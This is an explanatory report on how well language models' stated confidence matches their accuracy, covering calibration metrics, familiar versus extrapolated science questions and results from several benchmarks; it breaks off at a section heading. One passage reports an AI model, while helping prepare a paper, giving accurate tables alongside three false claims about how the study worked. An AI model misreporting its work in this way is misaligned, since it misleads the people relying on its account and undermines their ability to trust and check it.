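# Calibration of language model confidence in familiar and extrapolated science

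## What calibration is, and what counts as familiar or extrapolated

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence of a forecast and how often such forecasts prove correct. A weather service that announces an 80% chance of rain on 100 different days is calibrated at that level if rain falls on about 80 of them. The term carries over to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If a model gives many answers with 80% confidence, calibration requires that 80% of those answers be right, and the same must hold at every other level. With c for the confidence in an answer and y for the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), a calibrated model satisfies

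Pr(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a well-calibrated model will still be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. An engineer needs that error rate to decide which answers to check. A model is overconfident when its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy.

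Developers rarely publish calibration metrics. Hu and colleagues checked the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who must choose how to measure a model's confidence and how to score it, and both choices affect the result.

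### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model for its stated confidence, which is the probability or rating it gives for the correctness of its answer. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but the weakness is that the reply is itself generated text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that training text teaches a model to imitate the way people sound when they are sure, but not how accurate such people tend to be. Theirs is a position paper from a company that builds a rival kind of model, but experimental evidence supports their concern. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models ready-made answers to rate. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a plausible wrong answer to the same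 question.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before a model reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns the answer it has produced.

Token probability estimates confidence from the probabilities the model computes as it generates text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. This estimate depends heavily on the text before the answer. When they held the answers fixed and changed only that text, the mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the model looked underconfident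 in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the longer prompt.

Output consistency is the share of repeated attempts at a question that end in the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. Treating that share as a probability of being correct also requires assuming that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world, an assumption made explicit in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026). A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example by giving the same incorrect answer in all sixteen of sixteen attempts.

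Names for confidence measures can mean different things in different papers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "self-consistency" is the average stated confidence among the answers that agree, and "token probability" comes from the digits of the model's stated confidence rather than from its answer.

### Four measures and one invented example

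A familiar question has an answer within well-established, widely documented knowledge. An extrapolated question goes beyond the documented conditions, the published results or the problems already solved. Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions, each with 92% confidence, and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 extrapolated questions, each with 88% confidence, and gets 55 right. Its overconfidence is 2 points on the familiar questions and 33 on the extrapolated ones. With samples of this size, the standard error of the accuracy is 3 points for the familiar group and 5 for the extrapolated group, so chance could easily explain the 2-point gap but not the 33-point gap.

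Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to answers of many different confidence levels. The researcher sorts N answers into bins of similar confidence and compares, within each bin k of nₖ answers, the share correct (accₖ) with the mean confidence (confₖ):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

With ten bins of equal width, the answers at 92% and those at 88% fall into separate bins, and the ECE over all 200 is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.33 = 0.175. ECE does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 72.5% to every question, which is the overall accuracy in the example, would have an ECE of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that the result depends on the number of bins, and that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. This applies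 to familiar questions, where a model that gives 92% to every answer has an ECE of only 0.02 if nine in ten are right.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the root at the end:

RMS error = √[ Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² ]

RMS error gives large gaps more weight, so the example scores 0.234 instead of 0.175. If both groups fell into one wide bin, the score would drop to 0.175 even though the model hadn't changed. This makes scores harder to compare across studies, because researchers bin differently. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses bins of about 40 answers. Like ECE, RMS error doesn't penalize a model for giving every answer the same confidence, provided that confidence matches its overall accuracy.

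The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is 0.90 × 0.08² + 0.10 × 0.92² = 0.090 for the familiar group and 0.55 × 0.12² + 0.45 × 0.88² = 0.356 for the extrapolated group. Unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. But it also depends on accuracy, so a high Brier score alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident. When every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.2475 + 0.1089 for the extrapolated group. Even with its confidence corrected to 55%, the model would score 0.2475 there, far worse than on the familiar questions, because it is right less often.

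The last measure concerns ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(c₊ > c₋) + ½ × Pr(c₊ = c₋)

Here c₊ is the confidence in the correct answer and c₋ is the confidence in the wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

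RMS error and AUROC can differ widely between confidence sources. Matta and colleagues tested all three kinds of source on one reasoning model with 1,500 short factual questions. They took the token-based confidence from the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer. Output consistency had an RMS error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825, while the other two sources had RMS errors of 0.778 and 0.700 and AUROCs below 0.6.

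| Invented example | 100 familiar | 100 extrapolated | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.330 | 0.175 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.020 | 0.330 | 0.234 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.356 | 0.223 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

### Why the two groups need separate scores

Every answer within a group has the same confidence, so confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones there. The AUROC in the bottom row of the table is therefore 0.5 for each group, but it is a respectable 0.72 over all 200 answers.

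Counting the pairs explains it. There are 145 right answers and 55 wrong ones, which makes 7,975 pairs. In 4,050 of them the right answer is familiar and the wrong one extrapolated, so 92% beats 88%. In 550 the reverse holds. The remaining 3,375 pairs come from within one group and tie. Half credit for the ties gives (4,050 + 1,687.5) / 7,975 = 0.72. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the same split as a general formula:

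AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example λ is 0.42, the within-group value is 0.50 and the between-group value is 0.88. All the apparent skill comes from the comparison between groups.

The model did lower its confidence where it was less reliable, as a user would want, but only by 4 points when accuracy fell by 35. If its confidence had dropped to 57% instead of 88%, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.72, because the order of the answers would be the same. The size of the drop matters more to a reader deciding how far to trust an answer about untested conditions.

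The effect is common in real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how well a token-based score separated right from wrong reasoning attempts.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 among attempts at the same question, because on average 99% of the pooled pairs compared different questions. Bulut rebuilt a published method for predicting success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning and obtained 0.849 pooled but 0.496, or chance, within problems. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), confidence based only on the question's difficulty, regardless of the answer, also scored well, with an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

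Pooling question sets can change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compared confidence measures on four question sets, with accuracy ranging from about 0.4 to over 0.8. For one of the two models tested, a form of stated confidence scored higher than the paper's own method on the pooled data (0.698 against 0.650) but slightly lower when each set counted separately (0.656 against 0.660).

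Pooled ECE can also be misleading. The model that assigns 72.5% confidence to every answer has a pooled ECE of zero and a better Brier score than the original model (0.199 versus 0.223), yet it is underconfident by 17.5 points on the familiar questions and overconfident by 17.5 points on the extrapolated ones. Pooled ECE also depends on the mix of questions. With 180 familiar questions and 20 extrapolated ones, the original model's ECE would be about 0.05, which would nearly hide its failure on the extrapolated questions.

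So the groups must be scored separately, provided they are large enough. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) computed AUROC by subject area for 33 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, and found that confidence was on average least informative in formal subjects and science. Each individual model's scores by subject were much less stable. When the researchers split the questions at random, the subject scores from the two halves had a median correlation of only 0.157.

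### Four meanings of "extrapolated"

Cao (2025) explains in *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* that, in statistics, interpolation estimates a value within the range of known values and extrapolation estimates one beyond it. Cao applies "extrapolation" to any output that goes beyond a model's training data, including an invented citation. That definition is too broad for judging technical advice, since almost any newly worded answer would qualify. Four narrower definitions are based on what knowledge has been recorded, and each needs a different standard of truth.

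- Conditions outside the reference data. The question concerns a temperature, pressure, composition or scale beyond the range that anyone has measured or tabulated. Scoring requires a new measurement, or measurements that the model has not seen.
- Results later than the knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing published was in the model's training data. An answer exists, and the researcher can score the model against it as soon as it is public.
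- Problems nobody has solved. There is no answer key. A proof can still be checked step by step, and *TCSAlgBench* compares a model's confidence with whether a verifier accepts its proof, but a bare guess that a conjecture is true may have to wait years for a score.
- Matters on which experts are themselves unsure. Here the standard may be the experts' own degree of confidence, which is a judgement about the evidence and can itself be wrong.

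A question can count as extrapolated under one definition but not under another. For example, a routine measurement of a common alloy at an ordinary temperature may be published after the model's training cutoff but fall well inside the range of the reference data. The model might predict it correctly by interpolation. Good calibration on such recent results would be weak evidence of good calibration on questions about an alloy at a temperature no laboratory has reached.

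The machine-learning term "out of distribution" does not mean the same as "extrapolated". It usually means that test questions differ from those used in some stage of training. Finlay and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and then tested them "out of distribution" on sets that included TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions whose answers are familiar in the sense used here. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a rise in calibration error from 17.6 to 30.5 points on such a test for one method before its calibration training. A rise like this shows that calibration on one kind of question may not hold on another, but it does not measure performance beyond the scientific record.

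### Hard questions and unknown training data

A question can be hard without requiring extrapolation. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. Each question has a known solution, and its contributor had to supply a detailed rationale. Some ask for obscure facts, such as the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. The rules allowed material from unpublished research, so a few questions may lie beyond the published record. Extrapolation can also be easy, and estimating a liquid's density one degree past the last row of a table usually is.

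Selecting questions for difficulty also distorts measured calibration. Phan and colleagues tested each candidate question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The invented model was nearly calibrated on the full hundred familiar questions, but on the ten it got wrong, its confidence was 92% and its accuracy zero, an overconfidence of 92 points. Matta and colleagues argue more generally that calibration is a property of a model together with a set of questions, and that a model calibrated on the whole set can be badly miscalibrated on part of it. Some of the overconfidence on an exam built from questions that models failed therefore comes from how the questions were selected.

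Outsiders also rarely know what a model was trained on. Cao notes that the training corpus is unknown, and that a reader cannot tell whether it included a given newspaper's archive. Researchers therefore have to infer which facts are familiar, and they assume that a fact was in the training data because textbooks and handbooks repeat it. Sorting mistakes tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. If 20 of the 100 extrapolated questions in the example were actually familiar, the group's expected accuracy would rise to 62%, and its overconfidence would shrink from 33 points to about 27.

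### The engineering precedent

Engineers have long dealt with a similar problem. Many of their formulas are fitted to measurements, and a good handbook prints the tested range beside each one. For example, the Dittus–Boelter equation estimates heat transfer in turbulent flow through a pipe, and textbooks give it for Reynolds numbers (a measure of how turbulent the flow is) above about 10,000. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, with the properties of cold water, the equation gives a Nusselt number (the dimensionless measure of heat transfer) of about 12.6. But the flow at that point is smooth, and the correct value for a long pipe with walls at constant temperature is 3.66. Nothing in the calculation shows that the equation is being used outside its range, so the user can only tell from the printed limit.

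Extrapolation is still legitimate if it comes with an honest statement of error. In a 1942 report that Cao quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener judged a method of extrapolation by the probability that it would "yield an answer correct within certain bounds". A language model asked a question outside the documented range can appropriately express lower confidence, give a wider range for its answer, or decline to answer.

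When a question has a single right answer, a model can express uncertainty by stating lower confidence. In the example, the calibrated figure for the extrapolated group would have been 55%. The model would still have been wrong 45 times, but a reader would have known to check. For numerical estimates, a model can give a wider range, and calibration is tested by coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. A model should decline to answer when the evidence supports neither a lower-confidence answer nor a wider range. Vandeventer and colleagues define a system as calibrated if its ranges contain the truth at least as often as stated and it abstains when the available evidence falls below a set threshold.

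Calibration scores alone do not reward a model for withholding an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence. Withholding such answers may be better for users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

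## Examinations with known answers

Calibration is easiest to measure on an examination, because graders can check each answer against a key immediately. If a model's stated confidence is unreliable on questions that textbooks already answer, an engineer has little reason to trust it beyond established science.

### An examination in water engineering

*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, December 2025) presents Hydro-SE Bench, a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on dams, rivers and water supply. Experts collected or wrote 1,592 of them, and language models drafted the rest from passages in textbooks, industry standards, laws and statistical yearbooks. At least three experts reviewed each question. A typical question is about the main function of a settlement joint in a foundation. Nearly all of the material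 counts as familiar science because each answer appears in a published source.

Ten large commercial models scored between 74% and 80%, and six small open models scored between 41% and 68%. The large models averaged 83% on power systems and 79% on hydraulics, but 70% on industry standards, which change often and depend on local rules. Six of the ten large models did worst on questions about engineering practice, such as why a turbine failed or how to manage sediment in a reservoir.

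The researchers measured confidence for two models, the best in each size class. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had answered just over 79% of the questions correctly and GLM-4-32B 68%. The researchers gave each model the question again with its own answer and had it rate its confidence in that answer from 1 to 5.

GLM gave 81.4% of its answers the top rating, and DeepSeek gave 71.2% of its answers that rating. GLM's calibration curve, which plots accuracy against rating, lies below the line of perfect calibration throughout. GLM was right on 74.4% of the answers it rated 5 and on only 34.8% of those it rated 4. DeepSeek's accuracy rose steadily from rating 3 to rating 5 and stayed close to the line, with slight overconfidence. At the lowest ratings, DeepSeek was underconfident, with accuracy above the line.

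The line of perfect calibration depends on how ratings from 1 to 5 are converted to probabilities. If 5 means 100% and 4 means 80%, GLM was overconfident by 26 percentage points at rating 5 and by 45 at rating 4. If the scale runs evenly from 0% at rating 1 to 100% at rating 5, the overconfidence at rating 4 is 40 points. GLM's drop in accuracy, from 74.4% at rating 5 to 34.8% at rating 4, is the same under any conversion. This drop is more useful to an engineer, who can treat a 4 from this model as a strong warning.

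GLM rated too few of its answers below 5. Its figures imply that about 830 of the 4,000 answers were wrong but rated 5, roughly two-thirds of all its errors. Sorting its answers only by whether they received a 5 gives an AUROC of about 0.62. DeepSeek's ratings averaged 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones, a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale.

Hu, Shan and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's better calibration partly to its size, but comparing two models can't establish that. The same questions were also harder for GLM, and difficulty alone can produce overconfidence.

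Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published ChemBench, a comparable examination in chemistry, in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. They also asked models to rate their own confidence, and again found overconfident predictions. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are evidence that the problem extended to chemistry at that time but weak evidence about current models.

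### Hard questions that have answers

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam also have known answers, but most are far harder. The exam was a response to older tests becoming too easy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, notes that models now score above 90% on MMLU. Phan and colleagues ask each model for an answer and a confidence figure, and report the RMS calibration error. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and physics, chemistry and engineering together make up 20%.

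In early 2025 the models scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80 points. Those figures are now out of date, and filtering the questions against the models of the time had inflated the errors. The filtering did not use current models, so their results are less distorted.

On the leaderboard that Scale AI, a data company, runs for Phan and colleagues' exam, the highest accuracy is now 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points. The second-highest is 46.5%, with an error of 20 points. The table also shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

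| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Error if always certain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the leaderboard | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
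| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 95.6 |

The last column shows how much of the improvement since early 2025 comes from accuracy alone. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 points is barely lower than it would have been had the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. The model in second place had almost the same accuracy and an error of 20. RMS error can't be smaller than the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, so that model's mean confidence was at most 66.5%, and it must have reported confidence well below 100% for many of its answers.

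Newer models have scored higher in other tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured 55.5% accuracy for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 on the exam by Phan and colleagues. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions launched in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. No calibration errors are reported with these scores. At 80.2% accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 19.8 points, so a low error wouldn't by itself show that the model was less confident in its wrong answers.

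Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured calibration error. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding and later released a version of the exam that they keep correcting. If the estimate is right, an expert who answered all of those questions correctly with full confidence would appear overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

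### Why calibration error does not measure fabrication

Calibration error compares only a model's stated confidence with whether its final answer matches the key. High calibration error and fabrication, which is inventing content such as a nonexistent reference or a measurement nobody made, can each occur without the other. The leaderboard's notes nevertheless describe high calibration error with low accuracy as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination", and Hu, Shan and colleagues suggest that well-calibrated models are less prone to hallucination.

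If a model uses the right formula and data but makes an arithmetic mistake, and gives its result with 95% confidence, the answer adds to its calibration error even though the model invented nothing. If it makes up a density for an obscure compound and gives it 5% confidence, the fabrication hardly affects the calibration error.

A model can have a high calibration error because it is underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 97.7% of a set of reading-comprehension questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 75.6%. Its ECE was 0.22, higher than that of several models that got far more of the questions wrong.

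A correct answer can also hide an invented explanation. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes how Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results and, in the same tone, made three false claims about how the study worked. A score based on the numbers in the tables would have missed all three. Sánchez found them by checking the source documents, and a measure of fabrication must likewise check each claim against its sources. This single incident does not show how often such errors occur.

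The study by Michael and colleagues included a test with fabricated material. The researchers showed models 1,790 ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately fabricated, and told the models that the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence in these answers was 95.7%, although only 52.1% were correct. The mean confidence for o3 was 53.8%. The test measures whether a model recognises a fabrication it is shown, not how often it would produce one.

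### The hard-easy effect

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall, but the direction of the error varied by question set. On SciQ, a set of basic science questions, the models were right 91% to 98% of the time, and 10 of the 11 were underconfident. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, most were severely overconfident.

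As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy, so overconfidence grows. On easy questions, confidence is too low because it rises less than accuracy does. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

The logic puzzles are especially informative because they were hard for some models and easy for others.

| Model | Science: accuracy / confidence (%) | Logic puzzles: accuracy / confidence (%) |
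|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 / 92 | 36 / 86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95 / 95 | 38 / 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 / 92 | 45 / 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 93 | 95 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 95 | 97 / 98 |
| OpenAI o3 | 98 / 83 | 97 / 82 |

Seven of the eleven models solved fewer than half of the puzzles, and all seven were overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. The other four solved at least 95%. Three of those were overconfident by less than 5 points, and o3 was underconfident by 15. All the models were given the same puzzles, and each answer follows from rules stated in the question, so no missing measurement or unpublished result can explain the difference. The comparison covers only the 86 of 230 puzzles for which every model gave a usable response.

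Question sets that differ in difficulty also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could score each stated confidence against that probability instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome.

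With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did.

The models varied greatly in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. The researchers defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the probability of success for the best possible guess, and fitted the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it gave practically the same confidence whether the margin was one year or 20. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length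 before answering.

Memory may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage. The actuarial tables are public, and an automated check found clear use of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and in none of Claude Haiku 3's. The hard-easy effect remained in responses with no sign of such knowledge. For o3, the slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41 when only these responses were counted, though there were just 36 of them.

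A model that is calibrated over a whole set of questions will still show a hard-easy effect if it can't tell the hard questions from the easy ones, as with the invented model that gave 72.5% to every question. LifeEval also avoids this problem because each question states the margin, which a model can use to judge how hard the question is.

### Telling difficulty from extrapolation

Extrapolated questions are usually harder than familiar ones, so the hard-easy effect can easily be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate. The invented model's overconfidence rose from 2 points on familiar questions to 33 on extrapolated ones, where it gave 88% confidence and was right 55% of the time. Difficulty alone might explain this rise, rather than a failure to recognise the limits of documented knowledge. GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50 points on logic puzzles that don't test those limits, and a model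 may be similarly overconfident on any question that is hard for it.

A third group of questions would separate the two explanations. The researcher needs familiar questions that this model also answers correctly 55% of the time, such as long calculations with textbook data or obscure facts from handbooks. The effect of extrapolation is then

extrapolation effect = overconfidence(extrapolated) − overconfidence(familiar, equally hard)

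Accuracy is the same in both groups, so it cancels out and leaves the difference in mean confidence. If the model gives the hard familiar questions 86% confidence, extrapolation accounts for only 2 of the 33 points and difficulty for most of the rest. If it gives them 60%, extrapolation accounts for 28 points, and the model's confidence reflects ordinary difficulty but not the difficulty of extrapolating beyond the scientific record.

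Difficulty has to be matched separately for each model, because a puzzle that GPT-4o fails can be easy for o3. Picking familiar questions that the model got wrong would guarantee overconfidence in the comparison group. A sounder method is to run each question several times, use some runs to judge its difficulty, and score confidence on the others. The groups also need to be large. With 100 questions in each and accuracy near 55%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 7 points, so two groups that look matched may still differ in difficulty.

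LifeEval suggests another way to match difficulty when the answer is a number. A researcher could ask whether the model's answer is within 1% of the correct value for a familiar question and within 10% for an extrapolated one, then adjust the two margins until the model succeeds equally often on both. None of these methods work for unsolved problems, because nobody can yet calculate the model's accuracy on them.

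### Differences between recent models

Models with the same accuracy on the same questions can still differ in calibration, so difficulty doesn't fully explain calibration. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) tested 15 models in *Confidence Bench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know. Each model answered every question three times.

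Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.4%, but their expected calibration errors were 0.096 and 0.198. The hard-easy effect can hardly explain this twofold difference, since the models' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

The study's main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score with an accuracy of 76.0%. But the margin is small. Both Brier scores round to 0.103, and the ECEs, 0.086 and 0.069, differ by less than the variation between runs of the Gemini model.

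A comparison that adjusts for the effect of accuracy on the Brier score gives better support for the finding. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would score 0.143 at Gemini's accuracy and 0.182 at Claude's. Gemini's score was 0.040 better than this baseline and Claude's was 0.079 better, so Claude's confidence figures separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than Gemini's did. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam is a clearer example because the second-place model has about half the calibration error of the first-place model.

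Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested and had the worst Brier score, 0.367. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would have scored 0.1875.

The unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, come closest to extrapolation. Most models reported about 25% confidence in their answers, which is right for a blind guess among four options. The stronger models were underconfident because they guessed better than chance. So models can lower their confidence sharply when a question is obviously beyond them. A question about an alloy at an untested temperature is not obviously beyond them, because it reads like a textbook question.

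In September 2026 Sánchez published an audit of six models working as agents, which search through files with software tools before they answer. The models answered each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The figures below are calculated from the audit's confidence groups for two of the models.

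| Model and condition | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 82.9 | 98.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 78.9 | 97.7 | 18.9 |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 89.4 | 91.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 80.5 | 88.2 | 7.7 |

With the full folder, the two models were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twice as overconfident. With only the relevant documents, Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so a user could not have used its confidence to identify the 21 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. Like Sol, it adjusted too little when the search became harder, lowering its confidence by less than 4 points while its accuracy fell by 9.

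The difference between the two models is more reliable than the exact figures. Sánchez, the paper's only author and an employee of a company in this business, found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as a different date format. Such mistakes make every model look more overconfident than it is. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but this share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Claude Fable 5's accuracy with the full folder also excludes four wrong answers that had no confidence figure, and counting them would lower it to 77.9%.

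## Fluid and material properties beyond the textbook tables

Thermodynamics allows a closer comparison than a mixed examination because one program can compute the right answers for both ordinary steam and much less common fluids and conditions. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) used the program CoolProp to compute answers to 293 problems, mostly about water, air and one refrigerant. Six models answered every problem three times without software.

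The first of ThermoQA's three tiers has 110 lookups. Given a temperature and pressure, for example, the model must report properties such as density and enthalpy, a measure of the energy a flowing fluid carries. The second tier has 101 problems about single components, such as turbines and compressors. The third has 82 problems about complete cycles, such as a power station that combines gas and steam turbines, and each requires 15 to 60 numbers. A number counts as correct if it is within 2% of the computed value or within 0.5 of it in the stated unit.

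| Model | Lookups (%) | Components (%) | Full cycles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.9 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 81.0 |
| Grok 4 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 80.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 |

Düzkar measured accuracy but not confidence, so these scores cannot show whether any model was overconfident. A calibrated model would have to be less confident where the scores are lower.

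### Supercritical water

Above 373.95°C and 22.064 MPa, about 218 times atmospheric pressure, water is supercritical, and liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. Scores on the ten lookups in this region ranged from 45.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 89.5% for GPT-5.4, compared with 85% to 98% for all lookups.

One of the ten questions is about the enthalpy of water at 402°C and 25.3 MPa. The correct value is 2,585.8 kJ/kg. One model answered 1,887 kJ/kg, which is 27% too low and outside the 2% tolerance.

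Düzkar attributes the error to models memorising steam-table entries at common pressures and interpolating between them, which fails near the critical point because properties change so steeply there. In standard steam tables at 25 MPa, enthalpy rises by about 730 kJ/kg between 375°C and 400°C (from about 1,849 to about 2,579), but by only about 146 kJ/kg between 425°C and 450°C. The model's answer would have been nearly right for water about 25 degrees cooler.

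Linear interpolation between the table's entries for 400°C and 425°C, at 25 and 30 MPa, gives about 2,572 kJ/kg. Its error of 0.5% is much smaller than the model's. The question lies within the tabulated range, so the model's error reflects a failure of recall and interpolation, not extrapolation.

The true accuracy in this region may be even lower than the scores, because an allowance of 0.5 is generous for small numbers. The entropy in the same example is 5.148 kJ/(kg·K), so an answer almost 10% off would pass. The specific volume is 0.005994 m³/kg, and under the rule as written any answer from zero to 0.5 would pass. Düzkar noticed the problem for efficiencies and tightened the allowance for them to 0.02.

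### A refrigerant with good data and little text

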